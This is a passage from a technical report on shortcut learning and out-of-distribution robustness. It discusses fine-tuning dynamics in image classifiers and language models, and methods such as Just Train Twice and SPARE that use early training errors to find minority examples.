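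A different risk with the transformers is that they can reach a better solution and then lose it. Chou and Hoang repeated the experiments above with a weight decay of 0.4 instead of 0.1. At r = 0.9, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs still reached 100% adversarial accuracy at some point, only two fewer than with 0.1. But 15 of these 21 then returned to nearly the same performance as a network using the shortcut, and only six stayed at the better solution.

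It is unclear why the networks returned to the shortcut. The shortcut may need smaller weights than the sum, in which case strong weight decay would keep pushing the network towards it even though it misclassifies a tenth of the training data. Training may also have become unstable. A first test would be to compare the overall norm of the weights before and after the return, since the first explanation requires it to fall.

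Some runs with the weaker weight decay also deteriorated after generalising, so the published rates include runs that reached a good checkpoint but didn't end with one. Stopping such a run at the right time would preserve the core feature, but stopping a run that is still using the shortcut would prevent the network from learning the core feature. Chou and Hoang could tell these cases apart because they had 2,048 test sequences in which the shortcut was always wrong.

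## Whether starting from a pretrained model changes the pattern

The transformers that stopped relying on their shortcut late in training started from random weights, so they had to learn every feature they used. Most practitioners instead fine-tune a pretrained model, which has already learned features from a larger and more varied dataset. If the model already relies on the core feature, fine-tuning may weaken that reliance instead of building it, and OOD accuracy may be highest near the start. Alternatively, fine-tuning may follow the same course as training from scratch but begin further along.

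### A head start in the two-feature model

The two-feature model can produce either outcome. Pretraining corresponds to a positive initial core weight. With the same amplitudes, a_s = 1 and a_c = 0.1, starting at w_s = 0 and w_c = 3 gives r_c = 0.3.

Suppose first that both features always agree with the label in the fine-tuning data. Every gradient then points along (1, 0.1), which gives

r_s = 0.693 (1 − e^(−1.01t)) and r_c = 0.3 + 0.007 (1 − e^(−1.01t)).

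At t = 0.57, the shortcut starts to outweigh the core feature, and accuracy with the shortcut reversed falls from 100% to 0% and never recovers. Training accuracy is 100% throughout, and the loss keeps falling. r_c never falls, so the model still uses the core feature as much as it did before the shortcut overtook it.

When the shortcut agrees with the label only 90% of the time, as in the catch-up case, it overtakes the core feature at about t = 0.8. The core feature regains the lead at about t = 63, compared with t = 163 when w_c starts at zero. Accuracy under reversal falls from 100% to 10%, then returns to 100%.

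So the same head start leads to a permanent decline if the data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, and to a dip followed by a recovery if they do. The exceptions also determine whether pretraining has a lasting effect, because they leave only one best solution, which training reaches from any starting point. If there are no exceptions, many solutions fit the data equally well, and the one training reaches depends on where it starts. If r_c had started above 0.495, the core feature would have kept its lead permanently.

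### Effective robustness rises and disappears

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, followed pretrained image networks through fine-tuning. They measured effective robustness, which for a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)).

Here acc_in and acc_out are the model's ID and OOD accuracy, and β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the linear trend across other models predicts at ID accuracy x. They fitted the trend after applying the logit transform, log(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the ends of the scale much as the probit does. For CIFAR-10 and the newly collected test set CIFAR-10.1, the fit was

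logit β(x) = 0.8318 logit(x) − 0.4736.

A model with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should therefore have 82.6% on CIFAR-10.1, and a model with 97% should have 91.8%. Suppose a model has 92% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-10.1 at one checkpoint, then 97% and 91.8% at a later one. Its OOD accuracy has risen by 6.8 points, but its effective robustness has fallen from 2.4 points to zero.

The real networks behaved similarly. Andreassen and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. They also took networks pretrained on JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They tested the networks after every epoch. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then gradually disappeared, while ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising. On two of the other test sets for ImageNet, some effective robustness remained at the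 end. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

The peak rose with the share of JFT used for pretraining, then levelled off for the largest shares. It was also higher after pretraining on larger and more diverse datasets. Adding a second stage of pretraining on the smaller ImageNet dataset lowered it by about one point. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave more effective robustness than fine-tuning on the 5,000 easiest, although both sets gave lower final accuracy than 5,000 random images. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that the hard images may resemble CIFAR-10.1 more closely, or may simply be more varied.

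Pretraining appears to have changed which images were difficult for the networks. Among the ImageNet images that every ordinary model in the comparison misclassified, the best network at its peak classified 10% correctly. The researchers looked through all 237 of these images and found no common pattern.

Preserving most of a network's ImageNet accuracy during fine-tuning did not prevent the later decline in effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues tested whether forgetting the pretraining task explains the decline by mixing ImageNet images into fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Without these images, a ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time the network reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With them, ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63%, but the network kept no more effective robustness than without them.

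The checkpoint with the highest effective robustness had lower OOD accuracy than later ones, so these results don't support stopping early. They also don't show whether the networks moved from core features to shortcuts, because these test sets don't reverse a known spurious correlation.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

OOD accuracy itself can be worse when the shift is larger. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with linear probing, which here trains only a new last layer on the task. Across ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning had on average 2% higher ID accuracy but 7% lower OOD accuracy than linear probing.

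Their explanation uses a linear network with two layers. The first, B, maps an input x to features Bx, and the second, v, maps those to an output v·Bx. Pretraining supplies a good B, while v starts at zero or at random. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to B is a combination of the training inputs, so fine-tuning changes how B responds to directions that occur in the training data and leaves its response to all other directions unchanged.

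An example constructed for this report shows why this does damage. Inputs have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the network has one feature, which pretraining has set to 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. The correct output is 4/3 times this feature, or about 0.8x₁ + 1.07x₂. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero.

Linear probing learns only the multiple v. It reaches v = 4/3, which gives the correct output for every input, including those with x₂ ≠ 0.

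Full fine-tuning starts at v = 0 and changes both v and the feature's coefficient on x₁, b₁, at the same time. Under gradient flow, b₁² − v² stays constant at 0.36. Training stops when v·b₁ = 0.8, at b₁ = 1 and v = 0.8. The output is then 0.8x₁ + 0.64x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but has only 60% of the correct coefficient on x₂. Part of the needed change went into b₁, so v did not grow enough to correct the output's coefficient on x₂, because training left the feature's own coefficient on x₂ unchanged.

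Stopping early doesn't help, because v rises steadily from 0 to 0.8 and the coefficient on x₂ is closest to the correct value at the end. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result, a lower bound on the OOD error of fine-tuning that holds throughout training. The bound requires good pretrained features, a poorly initialised last layer and OOD inputs that vary in directions absent from the training data.

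The case also suggests the remedy, which is to fit the last layer by linear probing first and then fine-tune everything. Starting from v = 4/3, the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. With imperfect features it changes something, but less. The table gives OOD accuracy for five of the shifts and the average over all ten:

| | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
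|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL, a similar dataset | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Animal types to unseen subtypes | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Sketches to photographs and other styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average of ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Without the sketches, the average gap between fine-tuning and probing is five points instead of seven. On CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is very small, fine-tuning was almost ten points better than probing. It also did better when the pretrained features were weaker.

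Kumar and colleagues directly tested the prediction about early stopping. They chose the checkpoint and learning rate of each fine-tuning run by its OOD test accuracy, which a practitioner could not do. Average OOD accuracy rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing under the same kind of selection. The evidence for the mechanism is less striking. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of ID examples by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD examples by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction.

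Distortion can't also explain the loss of effective robustness, because Andreassen and colleagues saw the same rise and decline when they trained only the last layer. Fine-tuning also doesn't always make features worse under a spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues found that fine-tuning before retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy. They fitted the new last layer on balanced data after the features had changed, which avoids the mismatch in Kumar and colleagues' example. The Waterbirds test set also contains the same kinds of birds and backgrounds as the training set, but in different proportions, so it probably adds few new directions.

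### Changing only the first part of training

If the damage happens while the last layer is still poor, protecting the other layers briefly might be enough. Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested gradual unfreezing, in which training starts with only the top block of layers and the next block down becomes trainable every k steps.

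The best k raised OOD accuracy by 2.7 and 4.3 points on two image datasets with pretrained networks, and by about 2.3 points when a multilingual language model trained on English was tested in other languages. These are maximum gains, because the best k was picked using the OOD results. Waiting too long lowered both ID and OOD results.

Liu and Gurevych also tried to choose k using only the training distribution. They tracked the trace of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to small changes in its weights. The trace changes rapidly at first and then stabilises, and they set k to the point where it stabilised. This raised OOD accuracy from 35.3% to 37.9% on one of the image datasets and beat 90% of randomly chosen values of k.

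Gradual unfreezing also helped networks trained from random weights, so preserving pretrained features can't be the only reason it works. On noisy MNIST digits, the same rule raised accuracy from 33% to 54%, with a standard deviation of about ten points for each figure. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the gain was only 1.2 points. Liu and Gurevych found that gradual unfreezing made small-batch gradients agree better with the full-dataset gradient, and they suspect that this reduces early learning of spurious features. They report that it also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but most of their evidence concerns noise, new image styles and new languages.

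### Language models and a card game

These studies, from 2021 to 2024, mostly used image classifiers. Their remedies kept the basic procedure but fitted the last layer first, unfroze layers gradually, or averaged the weights of different checkpoints. Since 2025 much of the debate has been about large language models. After pretraining, developers often apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce reference answers, and then reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A common summary of earlier comparisons was that SFT memorises and RL generalises.

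In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025, revised 2026), Jin, Luan and colleagues argue that this summary came from looking at only one SFT checkpoint. Their main task is a card game devised by Chu and colleagues (2025). The model receives four cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. During training, J, Q and K all count as 10. In the OOD test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states the new rule. With the cards 1, 3, K and 6, a correct training answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1), and a correct test answer is (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3.

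OOD accuracy peaked early, at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for a Llama model with 11 billion parameters and at checkpoint 120 of 800 for Qwen-2.5-7B. It then declined, although the loss on ID test data kept falling and ID accuracy kept rising. Ordinary early stopping would have given no warning. The companion paper of August 2025, Jin, Lv and colleagues' *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, gives the accuracies:

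| | Early peak | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

The test set has 234 problems, so Llama went from 41 correct answers down to 21 and then up to 36, while Qwen went from 46 to 40 and back to 46. With this many problems, an accuracy near 18% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and choosing the best of many checkpoints overstates the peak. Llama's decline is probably real, but Qwen's could be noise.

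Much of the early rise came from learning the answer format. In a run that Jin and colleagues analysed in detail, 80% of attempts at checkpoint 10 had an invalid format, and the model solved no OOD problems. By checkpoint 50, almost every attempt had a valid format and accuracy was 12.4%. Accuracy reached 17.5% at checkpoint 140, but that meant solving only 12 more problems.

During this further rise, the loss on OOD answers was already increasing. Jin and colleagues explain this by separating the task into two steps, writing down the cards' values and finding a formula. OOD accuracy is then

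P(correct values) × P(correct formula, given correct values).

The model became less likely to write 11, 12 or 13 for a court card, but more likely to get the arithmetic right when it did. To take invented numbers, if these probabilities went from 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.50 and 0.35, accuracy (their product) would rise from 12% to 17.5%. If they then went to 0.20 and 0.45, it would fall to 9%. Accuracy can therefore rise to an early peak even while the model uses the stated rule less and less.

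### Declines on general benchmarks

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on worked solutions to mathematics problems, then applied RL on other mathematics problems. They tested it on six benchmarks outside mathematics:

| | Best OOD checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.93 | 32.80 | 33.92 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 27.65 | 26.42 | 32.10 |
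| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 67.14 | 65.71 | 71.43 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |
| Safety | 74.50 | 70.10 | 72.90 |
| Average | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |

The best checkpoint here seems to be the model before any fine-tuning, since its scores match those the paper gives elsewhere for the base model. If so, OOD performance was highest at the start, rather than rising and then falling.

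About 85% of the decline in the average score came from instruction-following, truthfulness and safety, while scores on the three knowledge benchmarks fell by little more than a point each. RL then barely improved instruction-following, but it raised two of the knowledge benchmarks more than four points above the original model. Part of the recovery in the average therefore came from improvement beyond the original model, which fits poorly with Jin and colleagues' view that RL mainly restores what SFT removed.

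### Which checkpoints reinforcement learning can repair

For Llama on the card game, RL raised OOD accuracy only when it started from SFT checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, where ID accuracy was between about 40% and 80%. Jin and colleagues attribute these limits to the rewards. RL trains a model by comparing its better answers with its worse ones, so the model learns little if almost all answers fail or almost all succeed. For example, if the model answers each problem four times, it has both successes and failures on 88% of problems when its success rate is 50%, but on only 19% when it is 95%.

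A second series of runs, with Qwen and a different RL algorithm, had similar limits. RL raised OOD accuracy at all eight checkpoints tested from 400 to 1,100 and lowered it at all eight outside that range. Most of the differences are only a few points, so their consistency is more persuasive than any one of them. ID accuracy was only 61% at checkpoint 1,200, where RL began to lower OOD accuracy again, so a shortage of mixed results probably doesn't fully explain the upper limit. OOD accuracy before RL was also irregular in this series, falling from 19.7% at checkpoint 100 to 12.0% at 900 and then returning to 18.0% at 1,300.

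To locate the changes behind the decline, Jin and colleagues split the model's weight matrices into singular vectors (directions) and singular values (their strengths). Fine-tuning hardly altered the singular values, and restoring them from an earlier checkpoint had almost no effect on accuracy. Restoring the earlier vectors substantially changed ID and OOD accuracy in Llama, though Qwen's OOD accuracy changed fairly little. In the companion paper, they report that restoring the vectors for the largest fifth of the singular values, or for the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70–80% of OOD performance.

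They conclude that rotation of the singular vectors drives both the decline and the recovery. Restoring all the vectors is weaker evidence for this mechanism than it may appear. If the singular values barely change, it nearly restores the whole earlier matrix, so the earlier behaviour should return too. The partial restorations are more informative because they show which layers and directions matter.

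Jin and colleagues ran a better test by intervening during training, removing the part of each gradient that lay along the top singular vectors. At checkpoint 800, OOD accuracy was 11.5% with this intervention and 6.0% without it, and ID accuracy was also slightly higher with it. The OOD advantage had disappeared by checkpoint 1,100 but was three points at 1,200. The researchers call the method preliminary.

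### Declines that reverse with longer training

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the opposite pattern. They fine-tuned models that had only been pretrained, including Qwen3-14B, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions that another model had written and a program had checked. After one pass through the data, mathematics scores had improved greatly, but scores on some other tasks had barely changed or had fallen, as in earlier studies. When training continued for eight passes, performance on several out-of-distribution benchmarks dipped, then recovered and ended above the original model's.

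Response length may help explain the early dip in performance. The models' answers grew much longer early in training, when performance was worst, and kept exploring unproductive approaches. The answers became shorter as performance recovered, and the models checked their work more in the correct ones. This resembles the catch-up pattern, in which a network first learns what is easy to imitate. But some early answers may also have reached the length limit before giving a result, which would exaggerate the dip.

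Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With 640 training steps, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on a science benchmark, while one pass through 20,000 problems gave 46.8%. But with 16 passes and a doubled learning rate that never decreased, OOD performance recovered and then fell again. ID performance fell at the same time, so an ordinary validation set would have detected the problem.

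The result also depended on the data. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B at the end of training on different datasets:

| | Before SFT | Long checked solutions | Same, final summaries only | NuminaMath | Arithmetic game, long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77.8% | 95.1% | 82.4% | 74.8% | 91.5% |
| Coding | 37.5% | 55.1% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 43.8% |
| Science | 44.1% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 38.4% | 53.0% |
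| Following instructions | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 52.8% | 61.3% |

NuminaMath, the dataset with lower-quality solutions, made the model worse at all four tasks, including mathematics. Long solutions to a simple arithmetic game improved coding and science, which suggests that methods such as checking and backtracking transferred. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, likewise concludes that the structure and quality of such data matter more than the amount.

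Longer training does not always help, however. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models gained little or got worse, and that safety deteriorated even in models whose reasoning improved. In Jin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 54% on instruction-following before SFT, 47% at checkpoint 600 and 39% at checkpoint 2,400, with no sign of recovery. Model size may explain the difference, but so may the data and each model's initial abilities.

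### Varying the rule in the prompt

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) returned to the card game in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and found a simpler cause for the decline. Every training prompt states that J, Q and K count as 10, so the model can learn to replace K with 10 without reading the rule. The stated rule is the core feature here, and the fixed replacement is a perfect shortcut because no training example contradicts it.

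They tested this by giving the model prompts with a new rule but scoring its answers by the training rule. They did the same with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid and the prompt names the commands for each move. Success under the old rule stayed close to in-distribution performance on Sokoban and for a Llama model on the card game. These models could still solve the problems, but only as if the prompt had not changed. Only Qwen2.5-7B on the card game kept some of its ability to use new rules.

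Lin and colleagues then varied the rule during training but kept the same loss function. For example, court cards counted as 8 in some prompts and as 7, 8 and 9 in others. Accuracy under unseen rules improved greatly and ID accuracy stayed high. When the prompt stated a new rule, answers that matched the old one became much rarer. The two-feature model predicts this result when exceptions to a perfect shortcut enter the data.

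It also counts against the argument in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) that memorisation comes from the SFT objective and not from data quality. The evidence for that argument is that SFT lowered OOD performance even when the training solutions contained errors and detours. Such solutions vary the steps to the answer but not the rule, so the shortcut still works on every training example. A theoretical result in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In a simplified setting, SFT generalises to new mixtures of solution methods as long as each method was common enough in training, while RL generalises to any mixture.

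*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found little or no OOD decline in models that process images and text when the training answers came from another model of the same family, and larger declines when they came from other sources. The paper proposes that the cause is forgetting, rather than a shortcut, and that the model may forget less when trained on familiar answers because they require less change to it.

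### Telling forgetting from a change in reliance

A lower OOD score after fine-tuning could mean that the model has lost an ability, or that it still has the ability but no longer uses it. The two papers on the card game define OOD differently. In the companion paper, Jin and colleagues use the term for general abilities acquired in pretraining that SFT does not target. That definition makes any decline look like forgetting, although the test itself changes one rule of the game.

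Three explanations for the decline on the card game predict different results on a late checkpoint:

| Test | Relies on the training rule | Has forgotten how to follow instructions | Has forgotten arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule, scored by the new rule | low | low | low |
| New rule, scored by the training rule | high | high | low |
| Court cards replaced by the numbers 11, 12 and 13 | high | high | low |
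| Unrelated instructions | high | low | high |

Most of these studies report the OOD test in the first row, which can't separate the explanations. Lin and colleagues provided the test in the second row and largely ruled out a loss of arithmetic. For the last row, Jin and colleagues report that instruction-following stayed at 27% for Llama and rose from 63% to 67% for Qwen between the early peak and the end of SFT. Together these results favour a change in reliance as the explanation.

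Llama may also have changed in other ways. Its accuracy on common-sense questions, where the rule for court cards is irrelevant, fell from 81% to 62% over the same period, and RL brought it back only to 69%. The model may have lost some knowledge, or it may have started to answer in the format of the card game. Counting invalid answers separately would help show which.

The mathematics experiments are harder to interpret because nobody has identified a shortcut whose use could be measured. A brief retraining test could still help distinguish a change in reliance from forgetting. If a few dozen varied examples restored a late checkpoint's score but did not improve the original model, the network had probably kept the ability. If recovery took about as much data as first learning the ability, the model had more likely forgotten it. Repeating the test at several checkpoints would show whether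 a decline that begins as a change in reliance later becomes a loss of the ability.

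## What early errors reveal about the order of learning

If a network has learned the shortcut and little else, the training examples it misclassifies should be the minority examples. Several methods for raising worst-group accuracy depend on this. They train a model briefly, treat the examples it misclassifies as likely minority examples, and give those examples more weight when training a second model. If networks learn the core feature at the same time as the shortcut, the early errors should be a poor guide to which examples are in the minority, and the second model should gain little. Whether these methods work is therefore evidence about the order of learning.

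### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest version:

1. Train a model on the full dataset for T epochs with ordinary training.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second model on the new set with ordinary training.

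They chose T and λ using group-labelled validation data, which gave T = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds and T = 1 and λ = 50 for CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by four percentage points on Waterbirds and almost eight on CelebA.

The first model's 60 epochs amounted to brief training because the learning rate was 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate that worked best for ordinary training. Measured by learning rate times steps, they were equivalent to 0.6 epochs at the ordinary rate. The model also had a strong penalty on large weights.

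When Liu and colleagues varied the length of this first stage, T, from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side. A longer first stage lowers accuracy because the model eventually fits the minority examples, which then leave the error set. The lower accuracy with a shorter first stage is surprising if the network learns the shortcut first. One possible reason is that only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a barely trained network may classify almost every bird as a landbird. Its error set would then contain almost all of the 1,113 waterbirds, only 56 of which are minority examples.

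### What the error set contained

Liu and colleagues report how common each group was in the Waterbirds error set compared with the training set. Together with the group sizes, these rates give approximate counts:

| | Training images | In the error set | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70 | 38% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 88% |
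| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 139 | 13% |

The error set contained about half of the minority examples, but more than half of it consisted of majority examples. Most of these were waterbirds on water, which a model using only the background would have classified correctly. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model misclassified them because waterbirds are the rarer class.

Removing these apparent mistakes, the waterbirds on water, from the error set lowered the second model's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. The method therefore needs roughly the right mix of groups, but not the particular images that the first model misclassified. Part of its benefit comes from balancing the classes, which would help regardless of the order in which the network learned its features.

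The label mattered even more on CelebA. By the same calculation, the error set included 95% of blond men and about half of blond women, but under 3% of dark-haired people of either gender. Dark-haired women are minority examples too, but the model rarely misclassified them, so it was not equating women with blond hair. Most women in CelebA have dark hair, so a model using only gender would be most accurate if it predicted dark hair for everyone. The errors are consistent with a model that began that way and was already learning to recognise blond hair, more readily in women than in men.

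Liu and colleagues also tried updating the error set with the second model's current mistakes, which worked less well when they updated it more often. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs and 77.1% with updates every 10. Once a model has trained on upweighted minority examples, it makes different mistakes, so its errors no longer identify the same groups.

### A deliberately biased first model

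*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks at once and pushes the first to rely on the shortcut more than ordinary training would. It multiplies each example's gradient by p^q, where p is the probability the first network gives the correct label and q is a positive constant, so examples that network already classifies well count for more. The second network's training gives more weight to examples on which the first network's loss is higher than its own. On a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST, where colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, this method reached 74.0% accuracy on a test set with no such correlation, compared with 50.3% for ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 49.9% when the first network used the ordinary loss instead. Ordinary training had already taught that network part of the core feature, so its losses were a poor guide to which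 images had colours that didn't match the digit.

### Grouping examples by early output

A network's outputs contain more information than its errors, because they also show how confident it is. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) uses these outputs to separate the groups. It builds on an earlier result that a wide two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. The paper proves that, during this period, each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the product of its squared size, its correlation with the label and the training time. This matches the early behaviour of the two-feature model, where r_i ≈ a_i² m_i t. If the shortcut is large and strongly correlated with the label, the outputs for majority examples move quickly towards the correct label, while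 those for minority examples move away from it.

A second theorem describes the network slightly later, once this nearly linear stage has converged. It uses each feature's noise-to-signal ratio R, which is the standard deviation of the noise along the feature divided by the feature's size. On majority examples, the core feature's contribution to the output is at most

√2 · R_s / R_c,

plus terms that shrink as the dataset and the input dimension grow. Since the target output is ±1, the shortcut dominates if R_s is much smaller than R_c.

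A simplified calculation suggests that any difference in this direction is enough to put the shortcut ahead. Suppose a linear model sees only majority examples, and each feature equals the label times its size, plus independent noise. The least-squares solution then weights the features so that

shortcut contribution / core contribution = (R_c / R_s)².

If the shortcut's ratio is half the core feature's, the shortcut contributes four times as much. In this case, the theorem's looser bound would allow a core contribution of up to 0.71.

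The theorem assumes that minority examples become a vanishing share of the data, so we can conclude little from it about how they affect the network later. Yang and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that the network keeps the shortcut because the shortcut has already removed most of the loss on majority examples, and that the network then overfits the minority. This is close to the view that an early shortcut blocks core features.

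The SPARE method trains a network for one or two epochs and clusters its outputs separately within each class. It then trains on batches that sample the smaller clusters more often. Clustering within classes avoids the problem that filled the error set with waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy reached 91.6% on Waterbirds with clusters from epoch 2 and 90.3% on CelebA with clusters from epoch 1.

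SPARE's improvement over Just Train Twice is only partly evidence that its groups are better, because more of the improvement comes from its sampling method. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, Just Train Twice scored 83.1%. Applying its copying step to SPARE's groups raised the score to 86.2%, and switching to SPARE's own sampling raised it to 91.6%. The three-point gain from the groups is also smaller than the standard deviation of either the 83.1% or the 86.2% result.

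The right time to form clusters also depends on pretraining. The Waterbirds and CelebA networks were pretrained, but Yang and colleagues trained another network from random weights on nine broad classes of ImageNet images. They inspected its clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8, and by epoch 8 one insect cluster consisted of images with green leaves. The network also misclassified many frogs as insects. Balancing the clusters raised accuracy on frogs in the minority group from 80.8% to 92.3%. Nobody had labelled the green-leaf shortcut in advance, so early outputs can sometimes reveal unknown shortcuts.

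### How deep in the network an answer settles

Murali and colleagues look for shortcuts in a network's layers instead of its errors. They use prediction depth, a measure that Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021. At each layer, the experimenter classifies an image by the labels of the training images with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this answer stays the same. If the answers at six successive layers are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the depth is 4. Images with easy features tend to have a low depth.

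In Murali and colleagues' experiments, the average depth was 1.1 for a white patch, 2.2 for handwritten digits, 3.9 for clothing, 5 for Japanese characters and 6.8 for aeroplanes and cars. In nearly all their results on stacked images, including the clothing pairs described earlier, networks relied on the core feature when it was shallower than the spurious one and ignored it when it was deeper. The exception was a patch-based shortcut paired with digits, where accuracy with the shortcut blanked out averaged 69% and varied widely between runs. They conclude that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature.

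Nam and colleagues found the same asymmetry by swapping which feature the model had to classify. When the task was to classify digits, their correlation with colour reduced accuracy from 96% to 50%. When the task was to classify colours, the same correlation had almost no effect. In the digit task, the loss on minority examples first rose and began to fall only after the majority loss was near zero. In the colour task, the two losses were almost indistinguishable.

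However, a harder shortcut can still do harm if it predicts the label better than the core feature does. In Murali and colleagues' stacked images, the core feature predicted the training label perfectly, so a harder shortcut had nothing to add. In the two-feature model with a small but perfectly predictive shortcut, the network relies on the larger core feature at first and switches to the shortcut later, so early measurements would not reveal the problem.

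Prediction depth can reveal easy shortcuts early in training. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, so a visible drain is a shortcut. After one epoch, many images already had a prediction depth of 4 or 40, and these counts barely changed during the rest of training. The number with a depth of 88 grew as the network learned harder images. Heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant details. The final network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one with probability 0.94 if the sick patient had a drain and 0.74 otherwise.

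A low prediction depth doesn't show that a feature is spurious, since an easy core feature would produce the same pattern. Murali and colleagues therefore treat a low depth as suspicious mainly when the task is hard even for experts. Because prediction depth measures how easily an answer can be decoded at a layer, a further test is needed to show that the model relies on the feature, such as comparing patients with and without drains.

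### When early errors mix two kinds of example

If a network learns the spurious and core features at once, as Qiu and colleagues observed with staircase functions, it misclassifies majority examples whose core feature is unclear and correctly classifies minority examples whose core feature is clear. This lowers both precision (the share of errors that are minority examples) and recall (the share of minority examples that the model misclassifies).

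A constructed example shows how much. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 training images are minority examples. The model's margin is r_c·g + r_s on a majority image and r_c·g − r_s on a minority image, where g is how clearly the image shows the core feature. Let g be normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The model misclassifies an image when its margin is negative, which gives the following errors at different levels of reliance on the shortcut:

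| r_s / r_c | Minority errors | Majority errors | Precision | Recall | Minority share after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 499 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| 2 | 421 | 13 | 97% | 84% | 47% |
| 1 | 250 | 216 | 54% | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 154 | 635 | 20% | 31% | 14% |
| 0 | 79 | 1,507 | 5% | 16% | 5% |

The last column is the minority group's share of the training data if each misclassified image appears 20 times. When the model relies mostly on the shortcut, upweighting the errors nearly balances the groups. When it relies equally on both features, nearly half the errors are majority images, and the minority share rises only to 28%.

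The best time to collect errors therefore depends on which way reliance shifts during training. If the core feature catches up, training moves the model down the table, so the errors are most informative soon after the model has learned the shortcut. If reliance on the shortcut grows late, training moves the model up the table, and an early error set would contain mostly hard majority images. On Waterbirds, the error set from Just Train Twice had about 45% precision and 50% recall, similar to the middle row. These figures don't show that its first model relied equally on birds and backgrounds, because many of the majority errors came from the class imbalance.

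*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) provides evidence that large errors are a reliable guide only on some datasets. The study selected 10% of the training images in several ways and trained a new model on each selection. One rule kept the images with the highest EL2N scores, which measure how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a version of Colored MNIST, photographs from MetaShift, and images of city and country cars:

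| Selected images | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
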